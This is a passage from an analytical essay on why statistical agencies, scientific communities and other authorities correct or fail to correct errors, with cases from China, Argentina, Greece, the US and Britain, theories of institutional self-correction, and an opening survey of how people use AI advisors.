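Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine, and when, from officials' decisions about grain. The central government decided how much grain to move between provinces, and provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 at the latest, provincial records show officials selling more grain back where the famine was worse. The central government did not begin to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The researchers conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine in 1959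 but the central government did not.

Another reading is that Beijing knew enough to act but did not. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the exaggerated reports in a private letter to Mao, who had him removed. Bernstein quotes Mao's admission in 1962 that there was not enough grain "but we insisted that there was". The provincial data can't show whether the government was uninformed or had punished the people who tried to inform it. In either case, local officials were afraid to report what they saw.

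Distant observers estimated the harvests somewhat more accurately. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) estimated the 1958 harvest at 210 million tonnes, close to the figure China later admitted. But it put the 1960 harvest at 185 million tonnes, 40 million too high, so it missed the worst of the collapse.

### Argentina's two inflation rates

Argentina's statistical institute, INDEC, had a good reputation until 2007. That January, with prices rising and an election due, Néstor Kirchner's government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pressing her staff for the names of the shops they surveyed, which were confidential by law. The government then dismissed or transferred many other specialists. For the next seven years INDEC reported annual inflation of roughly 7 to 11 percent, while shoppers, unions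 and some provincial statistical offices thought the true rate was at least twice that.

To check Argentina's official inflation figures, the economist Alberto Cavallo used software to record prices every day from the website of a large Argentine supermarket, starting in October 2007. He did the same in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, his online index showed prices rising by about 20 percent a year up to March 2011, compared with about 8 percent in the official index. In the other four countries, it tracked official inflation reasonably well, which shows that online supermarket prices don't generally exaggerate inflation.

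At the official inflation rate of 8 percent a year, a basket of goods that cost 100 pesos in October 2007 would have cost 130 pesos in March 2011. At the online index's rate of 20 percent, it would have cost 186. If both rates had continued until 2015, the basket would have cost 185 pesos by the official index and 430 by the online one. The actual rates varied, so these last two figures only illustrate the scale. A worker whose wages followed the official index over those eight years would have lost more than half their purchasing power. Investors who held bonds linked to the official index also lost money, and the government saved a great deal as a result.

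In 2011 Moreno fined private firms 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own inflation estimates, claiming that their methods were unsound. Opposition legislators, who could not be prosecuted for what they said in Congress, began announcing an average of the firms' estimates every month. This gave the public a rival figure without exposing any one economist. The *Economist* stopped printing INDEC's inflation figures in 2012. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data, the first such censure of any country. INDEC introduced a new index a year later, but private estimates remained higher.

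The real repair began after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. He put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, an economist whose firm Moreno had fined. INDEC suspended the index, rebuilt it, and resumed publication in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. INDEC warned users to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution. The correction took about nine years and required an election, so Argentina did not meet the definition of self-correction, even though almost everybody knew about the error from the start.

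In early 2026 INDEC had a less serious problem. Its price index still relied on a survey of household purchases from 2004 and 2005. The institute had prepared a replacement that used a survey from 2017 and 2018 and gave more weight to services. The government wanted to wait until inflation had fallen further, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February. The index was outdated but not falsified, and INDEC kept reporting price rises that the government could not have liked. Still, a government has some influence over reported inflation if it chooses when to change the index.

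### Growth and lights at night

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martinez (2022) looked for exaggerated growth figures in 184 countries. He compared the economic growth that governments reported between 1992 and 2013 with changes in night-time light recorded by satellites. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and no statistical office controls the satellites. If a dictatorship and a democracy brighten by the same amount but the dictatorship keeps reporting more growth, the dictatorship may be exaggerating.

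He found such a pattern and estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. A true rate of 4 percent would be reported as 5.4 percent. The gap was larger in the parts of national accounts that rely most on the government's own information, such as public spending. It appeared mainly in countries too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, where governments no longer have that reason to look poor.

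Light is a crude measure of an economy. A new steel mill and a new street of restaurants may add the same amount to output but different amounts of light, and dictatorships may build more mills. Martinez adjusted for the make-up of each economy and many other differences, but he could not rule out all of them. The satellites' sensors also could not register further brightening in city centres that were already very bright. His estimate is an average for a type of government, so it cannot show that a particular country lied in a given year.

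### The Greek deficit

Statisticians can also get into trouble for correcting a figure. Greece had been understating its budget deficit for years when Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, became head of its new statistical office in 2010. That November he raised the official deficit for 2009 from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of national income. The European Union's statistical office, which had refused to vouch for several earlier Greek figures, accepted his without reservation.

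In 2013 prosecutors charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit. His accusers said he had harmed Greece by helping its creditors demand spending cuts. Greek courts eventually cleared him of that charge, but in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for publishing the figure without putting it to a vote of his office's board. European statistical rules make the head of the office solely responsible for such decisions. In 2023, after a decade of legal proceedings, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial. His experience may discourage others from correcting Greek statistics.

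### How American payroll figures change

Healthier agencies routinely correct their figures. Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 businesses and government bodies how many people were on their payrolls. It publishes the result around the first Friday of the next month, before many of them have replied. It then revises the figure in each of the next two releases as late replies arrive and it recalculates seasonal adjustments.

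The bureau first estimated that American employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. It cut this to 14,000 a month later, and to a loss of 13,000 a month after that. Anyone who made a decision based on the first number had reason to be annoyed, but the revisions changed the bureau's count of all jobs, about 159 million, by only a tenth of one percent. The monthly change is a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in either can turn a gain into a loss.

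The bureau checks its survey against unemployment-insurance records each year and can correct errors that late replies would not reveal. The survey misses newly opened businesses, so the bureau has to estimate the jobs they add and the jobs lost at firms that have closed. It bases these estimates partly on past patterns, so they are least reliable when the economy changes direction.

The bureau could avoid most revisions by waiting three months to publish. But the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, would then have to act on older information, and many users prefer a rough figure now and a better one later. Agencies rarely revise consumer price indexes, though, because pensions and contracts depend on them. In June 2025 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that an error in vehicle tax data had raised its April inflation rate from 3.4 to 3.5 percent, but it did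 not revise the published rate.

### Rules that protect statisticians

A government that wants to hide bad news can delay a release, change a method or announce the good parts first. Many agencies therefore publish their release dates a year ahead and explain changes to their methods before making them. This makes interference easier to notice, since a late release or an unexplained change stands out.

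The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994. The principles say that agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds and publish those methods, and that agencies may comment publicly when somebody misuses their figures. Nobody enforces the principles, and Argentina's government largely ignored them for most of a decade.

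National laws can do more to protect statistical agencies from political pressure. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority to oversee the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and write a code of practice. The authority answers to Parliament, not to ministers. Ministers could still see many figures a day before the public, which gave them time to prepare excuses. The ONS ended this early access for its own statistics in 2017. The independence of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics depends more on custom. Its commissioner has a four-year term, but the president can end it early.

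### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and reduced its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. In a post quoted in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), he called the figures "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He also said she had faked figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and cited two later downward revisions as proof.

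The dates do not fit this accusation. The bureau announced the larger of those revisions, a reduction of 818,000, in August 2024, and the smaller one came four days before the election. A commissioner trying to help Harris would have held both back. The August 2025 revision was not unprecedented either. Bloom and colleagues examined 482 releases since 1985 and found larger revisions in 27 of them. The commissioner also has no part in collecting or processing the data.

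One can still reasonably complain that the first estimates were poor. Policymakers had spent the early summer thinking the job market was stronger than it was, and economists had warned for years that the bureau was short of money and that fewer people were answering its surveys. These are reasons to spend more on the surveys or publish later, not to suspect fraud. But the president's main evidence against the bureau was its revisions, which exist so that users can see it correct itself.

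Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A long-serving deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Matsumoto promised to leave any changes in methods to career staff and to announce them in advance. A few hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

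Outside observers have found no sign of manipulation. In May 2026 Straight Arrow News interviewed two former commissioners, one appointed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat, and several economists who use the data heavily. Erica Groshen, the Democratic appointee, said a group of former officials and experienced users was checking the figures "like a hawk" and knew what tampering would look like. A White House spokesperson told the outlet that the bureau had failed the country for years with unreliable data, but gave no evidence of rigging. The bureau has also kept publishing figures that no president would want, including monthly job losses, a jump in inflation and, in December 2026, its downward revision of September's job growth to 3,000.

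The figures have been honest since the dismissal, but the bureau may not be safe. The administration had already disbanded the bureau's outside advisory committees, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The government is reclassifying about 50,000 federal employees so that it can dismiss them more easily, and Groshen fears they will include statisticians. The bureau has also reduced the sample for its consumer price index and ended about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 left it without an unemployment rate for October, the first gap since the series began. The American Statistical Association found that the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent that September.

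### Twenty-five dollars for every dollar

Groshen and her co-authors tried to estimate how much harm the loss of trust did, using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index's average rose from 251.2 in the week before the dismissal to 378.0 in the week after.

Other events that week could also have raised the index. The revisions themselves were worrying, so the team used earlier releases to estimate how much revisions of that size usually raise it, and subtracted about 8 points. Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, also announced her resignation on 1 August, and there was news about tariffs. To allow for this other news, the team searched Google News for that week's articles mentioning "uncertainty". Of the 253 it found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so it attributed 18.6 percent of the remaining rise, or 22 points,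 to the dismissal.

To turn these points into money, Bloom and colleagues took an estimate from earlier research that a 90-point rise in the index lasting a month reduces industrial production by 1.1 percent. They assumed that 22 points would have 22/90 of that effect, that it would apply to the whole economy, and that one week would do 12/52 of the damage of a month. This gave a loss of $19.3 billion. They compared it with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million and concluded that trust is worth about $25 for every dollar the country spends on the bureau. (The exact ratio is 27.)

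The direction of this result is believable, but the number is unreliable. The index counts news articles, and the firing was widely covered, so it would have risen even if no company had changed its plans. When the team used a different search, comparing articles about McEntarfer with articles about Kugler, the estimated loss was $73 billion. Industrial production may also respond to uncertainty differently from services, which make up most of the American economy. The study covers a single event with no comparison group, has not been peer reviewed, and was co-written by a former head of the bureau.

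The ratio divides the estimated cost of one political shock by the bureau's budget for a year. It does not mean that an extra dollar for the bureau would produce $25, because doubling the budget would not have prevented the dismissal.

### When people stop answering

An agency can be honest, independent and legally protected and still publish bad figures, because it depends on the public to answer its surveys. In the American household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, about 90 percent of households responded in the early 2010s and fewer than 70 percent by 2025. People have grown tired of surveys, ignore calls from strangers and worry about privacy.

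Fewer replies make a survey less precise, but it is worse if the people who reply differ from those who do not. Suppose 5 percent of workers are unemployed, and 20 percent of them answer the survey, perhaps because they are at home more, but only 15 percent of people with jobs do. The survey will put unemployment at 6.6 percent. Writing to ten times as many households will not correct this, because the same kinds of people will still fail to reply. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less, but they need another source to know how large those groups are.

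The share of British households answering the Labour Force Survey fell from 39 percent in 2019 to about 17 percent in the summer of 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had switched to telephone interviews during the pandemic and recovered slowly afterwards. In October 2023 it suspended the survey's results because it judged them too unreliable to publish. It used estimates based on tax and benefit records until February 2024, when it resumed the survey results with a warning label. For more than a year the Bank of England had to set interest rates without reliable figures on how many people were working. In late 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a research institute, compared the survey with tax records and calculated that the survey might have missed 930,000 workers.

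The British government commissioned a review of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) from Robert Devereux, a retired senior official, who reported in June 2025. He concluded that most of the problems with its core economic statistics resulted from the ONS's own performance. Its leaders had been more interested in new, ambitious projects than in the routine work of maintaining the main surveys, and they had not welcomed bad news from their staff. No minister had asked for this, and the law protected the ONS from ministers, but that protection did not make managers listen to their own statisticians. Devereux also thought the top job was too much for one person to do well, and recommended that different people manage the office and serve as chief statistician.

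The national statistician, Ian Diamond, had resigned the month before, citing his health. The government appointed a separate permanent secretary to manage the office, as Devereux had proposed. The ONS moved money from less important projects to its main surveys, hired more interviewers and resumed visits to people's homes. The response rate began to recover. Since before the pandemic, the ONS has also been developing a replacement survey that people mostly fill in online. In 2025 it expected to switch to the new survey in 2027.

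## Explanations of why some authorities correct themselves

Political interference is only part of the reason authorities leave errors uncorrected. Britain's Office for National Statistics neglected its main survey without any minister telling it to. Many of the other explanations grew out of a debate among British scientists, starting in the late 1930s, about whether governments should plan research.

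### Planned science and its critics

The physicist John Desmond Bernal, a communist, thought science suffered from a lack of direction. Bernal (1938), in *The Social Function of Science*, wrote that there was no longer any technical reason for people to go hungry, and blamed outdated political and economic systems. He published a book with the same title the following year. *Science or Society?* (Tyabji, 1999) quotes its preface, in which Bernal described the "frustration of science" as disease, misery and early death for most people.

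Bernal's argument applies to errors as well as to hunger. If nobody coordinates research, work that brings no one money or fame tends to go undone, and checking other people's results is often such work. A planner could pay for it. Bernal did not expect planners to dictate the answers, and wrote that in science "not orders, but advice, determine action".

But Bernal's scheme did not protect scientists whose advice the government disliked. He admired Soviet planning, and he defended Lysenko in print after the 1948 session.

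His most persistent opponent was Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at the University of Manchester. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* traces Polanyi's hostility to planning partly to his 1935 trip to the Soviet Union. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) asks readers to imagine several people trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. The group does much better if everyone can see the whole puzzle, because each piece placed shows the others what to try next. A supervisor who decided every move would slow the group to the speed of one person. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by responding to each other's published results.

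He also had to explain how scientists keep up standards when each of them understands only a tiny part of science. He answered that their competence overlaps. A chemist can judge some physics and some biology, a physicist can judge some chemistry and some astronomy, and so on across all of science. If a field lowers its standards, scientists in neighboring fields can therefore criticize it. The physicists and chemists who voted against Lysenko's ally in 1964 were critics of this kind.

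Polanyi admitted that scientists' shared opinion sometimes suppresses good work. Other chemists had rejected his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces for decades before they accepted it. He still thought the risk worth taking, because journals would otherwise fill with the work of cranks. In 1947 the respected physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. Physicists ignored the result even though they could not find the mistake, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing.

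He also said that scientists would strongly discourage any new attempt to test whether acquired traits are inherited. So Western biologists also kept one of Lysenko's central ideas out of most laboratories. But a biologist who disagreed risked only their career, and could look for another laboratory or journal.

Fehér objects that Polanyi's jigsaw analogy shows at most that central direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. Polanyi's other evidence is also weak. In 1945 the Royal Society began listing neglected subjects that British universities should develop. A year later it sent the universities seven main recommendations, which had almost no effect. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices, but the recommendations may have failed because the Royal Society's committee had vague ideas and no power.

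Hayek (1945) made a related case against economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. The people who know these things cannot report them all to a central office. Statistics leave them out, because statisticians must combine goods that differ in location and quality. But prices pass on what people need to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. China's government lost this kind of warning when it closed the private grain markets before the famine.

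Hayek's argument applies less well to science. He conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody would still have to choose them. Soviet geneticists knew that Lysenko was wrong without needing knowledge that only farmers had, but they could not make the government listen.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people ask how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, instead of who should rule. He later argued similarly that no source of knowledge is good enough to deserve the last word, so we should ask how to find and remove errors. He thought scientists were objective as a group because they criticised each other, even if each of them was biased. But criticism corrects an institution only if somebody there has to answer it. Popper's account describes very well what Konstantinov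 did when he tested Lysenko's wheat in the 1930s, but it does not explain why Konstantinov's result changed nothing for 29 years.

### Norms, exit and hidden beliefs

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought kept science honest. *Universalism* means judging a claim without regard to who made it. *Communism*, in his sense, means that discoveries belong to everyone, so scientists should publish them. *Disinterestedness* means putting the truth ahead of personal gain, and *organized skepticism* means examining every claim before accepting it. Merton thought scientists behaved well because expert colleagues would check their work, not because they were unusually virtuous.

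The sociologist Ian Mitroff tested this picture by repeatedly interviewing 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. He reported in 1974 that they often admired colleagues who were fiercely attached to their own theories, and thought science needed such people. Scientists also follow norms less reliably when doing so could hurt them. In the survey by Rohrer and colleagues, researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own findings seldom made this public.

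In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an institution gets worse, people can leave or complain, and that leaving can make complaints less effective. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and the government covered its losses. Something similar may have happened to the Croatian Wikipedia. Dissatisfied readers could use the English edition, and the nationalist administrators stayed in control for about seven years after newspapers exposed them.

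Exit can also strengthen complaints. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that the flight of East Germans to the West in 1989 had encouraged protest among those who stayed. A resignation can itself be a protest. In November 1948 Sir Henry Dale, a former president of the Royal Society, resigned his honorary membership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A British group that opposed the planning of science printed his letter in *Papers on the Soviet Genetics Controversy* (1949). His protest probably did little for Soviet geneticists, whose foreign connections already made them look disloyal.

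People who can neither leave nor safely complain may pretend to agree. Timur Kuran, another economist, called this *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The pretense sustains itself, because people who see everyone else agreeing conclude that they alone disagree, and so keep pretending.

For example, suppose that ten biologists privately think Lysenko is wrong. One of them will say so whatever the others do. Another will speak if one colleague already has, a third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten speak. Now suppose that the second biologist is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues instead of one. The first biologist speaks, nobody joins her, and it looks as if nine out of ten biologists support Lysenko, although all ten still think he is wrong.

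This helps explain how more than 300 scientists came to sign letters against Lysenko within three years of Stalin's death, and why the secret ballot of 1964 mattered so much. Kuran accepted that his theory rarely lets anyone predict when such a change will come, because outsiders cannot see how timid people are. The theory also does not explain errors that nobody hides. Most Argentines openly disbelieved the official inflation rate, but the government kept publishing it.

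### Two reviewers and a single gatekeeper

An institution can also make mistakes because of how it combines the judgments of honest people. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a *polyarchy*, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it. The paper is about economic projects, but its reasoning also applies to factual claims.

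Suppose each reviewer passes 80 percent of good claims and 30 percent of bad ones, and they err independently. If both reviewers must approve a claim, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of good claims pass and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of bad ones do. If one approval is enough, a claim fails only when both reject it. That happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of good claims and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of bad ones, so 96 percent of good claims and 51 percent of bad ones pass. The last column of the table shows what gets through if 10 out of every 100 claims are good.

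| Arrangement | Good claims passed | Bad claims passed | Accepted out of 10 good and 90 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 8 good, 27 bad |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 9% | 6.4 good, 8.1 bad |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% | 9.6 good, 45.9 bad |
| Any two of three reviewers | 90% | 22% | 9 good, 19.4 bad |

The better arrangement of two reviewers depends on which mistakes do more harm. Strict review suits a drug safety agency, where one bad approval can kill people. Lenient review suits research, where others can refute a bad paper later but may never hear of a good one that went unpublished. Seventeenth-century Italy had a hierarchy, since a book needed approval from the licensing official and then the Inquisition. Europe as a whole was closer to a polyarchy, because a book rejected in Italy could still be printed abroad.

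The last row shows that a committee can do better than one reviewer on both counts, but it takes up more people's time. Sah and Stiglitz extended their analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

A single gatekeeper may be a poor compromise between strict and lenient review, because it will probably reject the same good claim again for the same reason. An author with several journals to choose from can try another. If three independent journals will each consider a paper, 99 percent of good papers eventually appear, along with 66 percent of bad ones.

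Gatekeepers also differ in ability. Sah (1991) argued in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that societies with few decision-makers will perform more erratically than those with many, even if their average performance is the same. If half of all candidates for gatekeeper are incompetent and nobody can tell which, a society with one gatekeeper has an even chance of getting an incompetent one. A society with ten, chosen independently, has about one chance in a thousand that all of them are incompetent. The society with one gatekeeper will sometimes do very well, but a very bad period can do damage that takes many years to repair.

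Sah thinks choosing the gatekeeper carefully helps only up to a point, because candidates learn to prepare for whatever test is in use, and selection rules change more slowly than the abilities a society needs.

### What copying costs

All these figures depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer just repeats the first one's judgment, two reviewers are no better than one.

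The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a group gains from independent judgment. Suppose nine judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If all nine copy one source that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time.

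Nine judges lose the whole benefit of voting together if five of them copy one source, because those five are a majority and the other four votes cannot change the result. If three copy it and six think for themselves, the majority is right about 82 percent of the time.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. If nine judges are each wrong three times in ten and decide independently, they will all give the same wrong answer only about once in 50,000 questions, so their unanimity is excellent evidence. If they all copy the same answer instead, they agree every time and are still wrong three times in ten. The newspapers that printed the false report of an armistice in 1918 had copied in this way.

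Condorcet's result also implies that independent voting helps only when the judges are right more often than wrong. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they all learned from the same misleading textbook, a majority vote of nine judges is right 27 percent of the time.

### When scientists hear too much from each other

Scientists who share results learn from each other's evidence rather than simply copying each other. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that sharing too much can also mislead them. In his computer model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new method that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists use whichever method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

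Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures 51 percent. A doctor who tries the new treatment on ten patients will see four or fewer recoveries about 35 percent of the time. If a few doctors have bad luck early and everyone hears about it, they may all go back to the old treatment. They then stop collecting evidence on the new one and never find out that it was better. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, some will probably miss the bad news and keep trying the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

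He illustrated this in 2010 with research on stomach ulcers. After an American doctor examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients in 1954 and found no bacteria, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Australia, found the bacteria and showed that the idea was right.

Zollman's 2010 paper also showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication. If scientists start with strong and different opinions, unlucky early results do not persuade them all, and a well-connected group can do very well. This gives some support to Mitroff's moon scientists. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question.

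In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model under many more conditions and found that fewer connections helped only in a narrow range, where the group was small, each scientist had little data and the two methods were nearly equal. The model therefore gives scientists no general reason to share less. If the new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and each doctor treats 1,000, bad luck will almost never hide its advantage, so a well-connected group is just as accurate as a less connected one and agrees sooner.

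Zollman's model therefore fits only questions where the evidence is scarce and hard to interpret. It also assumes that everyone reports results honestly and is free to try either method. In the Soviet Union, the government decided which methods biologists could use, so changing who talked to whom would not have been enough to save genetics.

### Harari on infallibility

The historian Yuval Noah Harari offered a simpler explanation in *Nexus* (2024). He argued that institutions differ mainly in the strength of their "self-correcting mechanisms", and that claiming to be infallible weakens them. An institution that has said it cannot be wrong must blame its mistakes on somebody else. His main example is the Catholic Church, and he pointed out that its apologies tend to blame its members and spare the institution. The pope's 1992 speech about Galileo fits this description.

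Harari thought science did better because scientists build careers by showing that others are wrong. In 1982 the Israeli chemist Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that was impossible according to the textbooks. His colleagues ridiculed him, but he won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Robinson writes in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* that Harari extended the contrast to politics, where he considered democracies largely self-correcting and totalitarian states largely not. Harari added that it is harder for an institution to maintain order if it keeps admitting mistakes. He thought science can keep admitting them because other institutions maintain order for it.

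Zsupan-Jerome (2025), a Catholic scholar, objects that Harari uses "infallible" much more broadly than the Church does. He applies the word to the Bible and the Church as a whole, as well as to the pope's teaching on faith and morals. She also thinks he overlooks how often the Church has changed its forms of worship, which she calls a history of self-correction.

Her point about the word is strong, since Rome was slow to withdraw even rulings it had never called infallible, such as those against Galileo. Her example of worship is weaker, because a church can change its practice often and still find it hard to admit an error. It can replace a prayer without saying that the old one was wrong, just as Rome dropped books from the Index in 1835 without comment.

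Stalin's government also shows that an authority can claim to be always right and still change its position. His 1950 article overturned the official doctrine in linguistics almost overnight, and he blamed the linguists for the old one.

Science may also be worse at correcting itself than Harari suggested. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, does not discuss Harari, but gives examples of how slowly science can correct itself. The chemist Justus von Liebig taught that protein powers the muscles, and in 1865 he began selling an "Extract of Meat" as a restorative. That year Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein. They measured the nitrogen in their urine, which shows how much protein the body has broken down, and found that their muscles had run mainly on fat and carbohydrate. Liebig defended his theory aggressively,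 and his extract sold for decades afterward.

Modern science has formal retractions, but they often reach few people. In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease because someone had falsified the data. Hu points to research showing that other publications still cited the trial favourably eleven years later, almost always without mentioning the retraction.

Hu also points out that everyone benefits from an accurate scientific record, but hardly anyone is rewarded for correcting it. Shechtman's prize is compatible with this, because he discovered something new. Scientists can gain a lot by overturning a textbook claim but very little by showing that an ordinary paper is wrong, and most errors are in ordinary papers.

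### Matched cases

The best test of these explanations is to compare authorities that were alike in most ways but had different results. The table compares two sciences in the same country, and a broadcaster and a statistical institute each at different times.

| Case | Outside check | Exit | Protected dissent | Capture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biology, 1948–64 | Weak, since harvests have many causes | Little | Almost none | Yes | Corrected publicly in 1965 |
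| Soviet physics, 1949–53 | Strong, from bomb tests | Almost none | Some, for weapons physicists | Largely avoided | Kept relativity and quantum theory |
| German radio, 1929–32 | Some, from a free press | Yes | Limited | Partial | Slowed the Nazis' gains |
| German radio, from 1933 | Little | Little | None | Full | Helped the Nazis |
| Argentina's index, before 2007 | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Good reputation |
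| Argentina's index, 2007–15 | Strong, from shop prices | Yes, despite fines | None | Yes | Far too low for most of the period |
| Argentina's index, from 2016 | Yes | Yes | Partly restored | Much reduced | Rebuilt, with a warning about old figures |

Soviet physicists and biologists lived under the same party, which claimed to be right about everything. They had learned the same scientific norms and had about equally little chance to leave. So none of Harari's point about infallibility, Merton's norms or the chance of exit can explain why physics escaped biology's fate. Planning does not explain it either, since the Soviet bomb programme was one of the most tightly planned research projects in history. Polanyi could reply that he objected only to planning pure science, and the bomb programme applied physics that others had already discovered. The clearest difference is the outside check,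 though physicists also had better spokesmen and no Lysenko of their own.

The German case isolates the effect of capture better, because the same stations came under new control. The reversal in radio's effect is the kind of swing Sah would expect in a society with a single gatekeeper. But the case is weak evidence about self-correction, because even before 1933 German radio favoured whichever government was in power.

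Argentina is the hardest case for explanations that rely on criticism or competition. Critics challenged the official inflation index, as Popper's account requires, and shoppers could see for themselves the prices that Hayek's account relies on. The index stayed wrong anyway, and private estimates could not help people whose wages or bonds were tied to it. Exit protects people only to the extent that they can stop using the authority's answer.

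The comparison with Soviet physics suggests that an outside check can protect experts when their ruler needs the right answer. Stalin wanted a working bomb, but Argentina's government had no similar use for an accurate inflation rate, so the same sort of check only embarrassed it.

None of this explains why managers at Britain's Office for National Statistics neglected routine work even though nobody had captured the office. Harari's emphasis on rewards and Bernal's complaint that nobody takes charge of dull but necessary work both fit this case better than theories about tyrants do.

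## How errors in AI advisors arise and get corrected

An AI advisor answers questions on almost any subject, like an encyclopedia, and reaches people directly, like a broadcaster. But it writes a new answer for each person, so two users may see different text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known example, appeared in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

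### Whether they are central authorities yet

In July 2025, Google said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached more than two billion people a month. Many of those people only wanted a list of websites. In October, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

AI advisors are still a minor source of news. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) describes the British media regulator's annual survey, in which 21 percent of adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month, while 80 percent had seen or heard news from the BBC. The average adult came across about 12 news sources a month. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports that AI use was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 37 percent. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public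 service media* (2026) quotes a Reuters Institute figure that 10 percent of people internationally used chatbots for news in 2026. The share was 7 percent the year before.

People ask ChatGPT about much more than news. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by a team that included OpenAI economists, found that the largest category of conversations was practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. The share of conversations in which people sought information rose from 14 to 24 percent in the year to July 2025. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about a rash or a tenancy agreement may not consult anyone else, but surveys provide little evidence of how often this happens.

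The market is concentrated. In Ofcom's survey, 13 percent of adults had used ChatGPT for news, about six in ten of those who had used any AI tool. Users can easily switch, since most rivals have free versions, but switching protects them only if the rivals make different mistakes.

Few users seem to check what they read. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it gives. In BBC research from October 2025, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 did. In a survey reported in YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine of the people who looked up facts with AI every day said they had never come across a hallucination, meaning a fact that an AI system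 makes up. They may have been lucky, or they may have seen hallucinations and believed them.

### How often the answers are wrong

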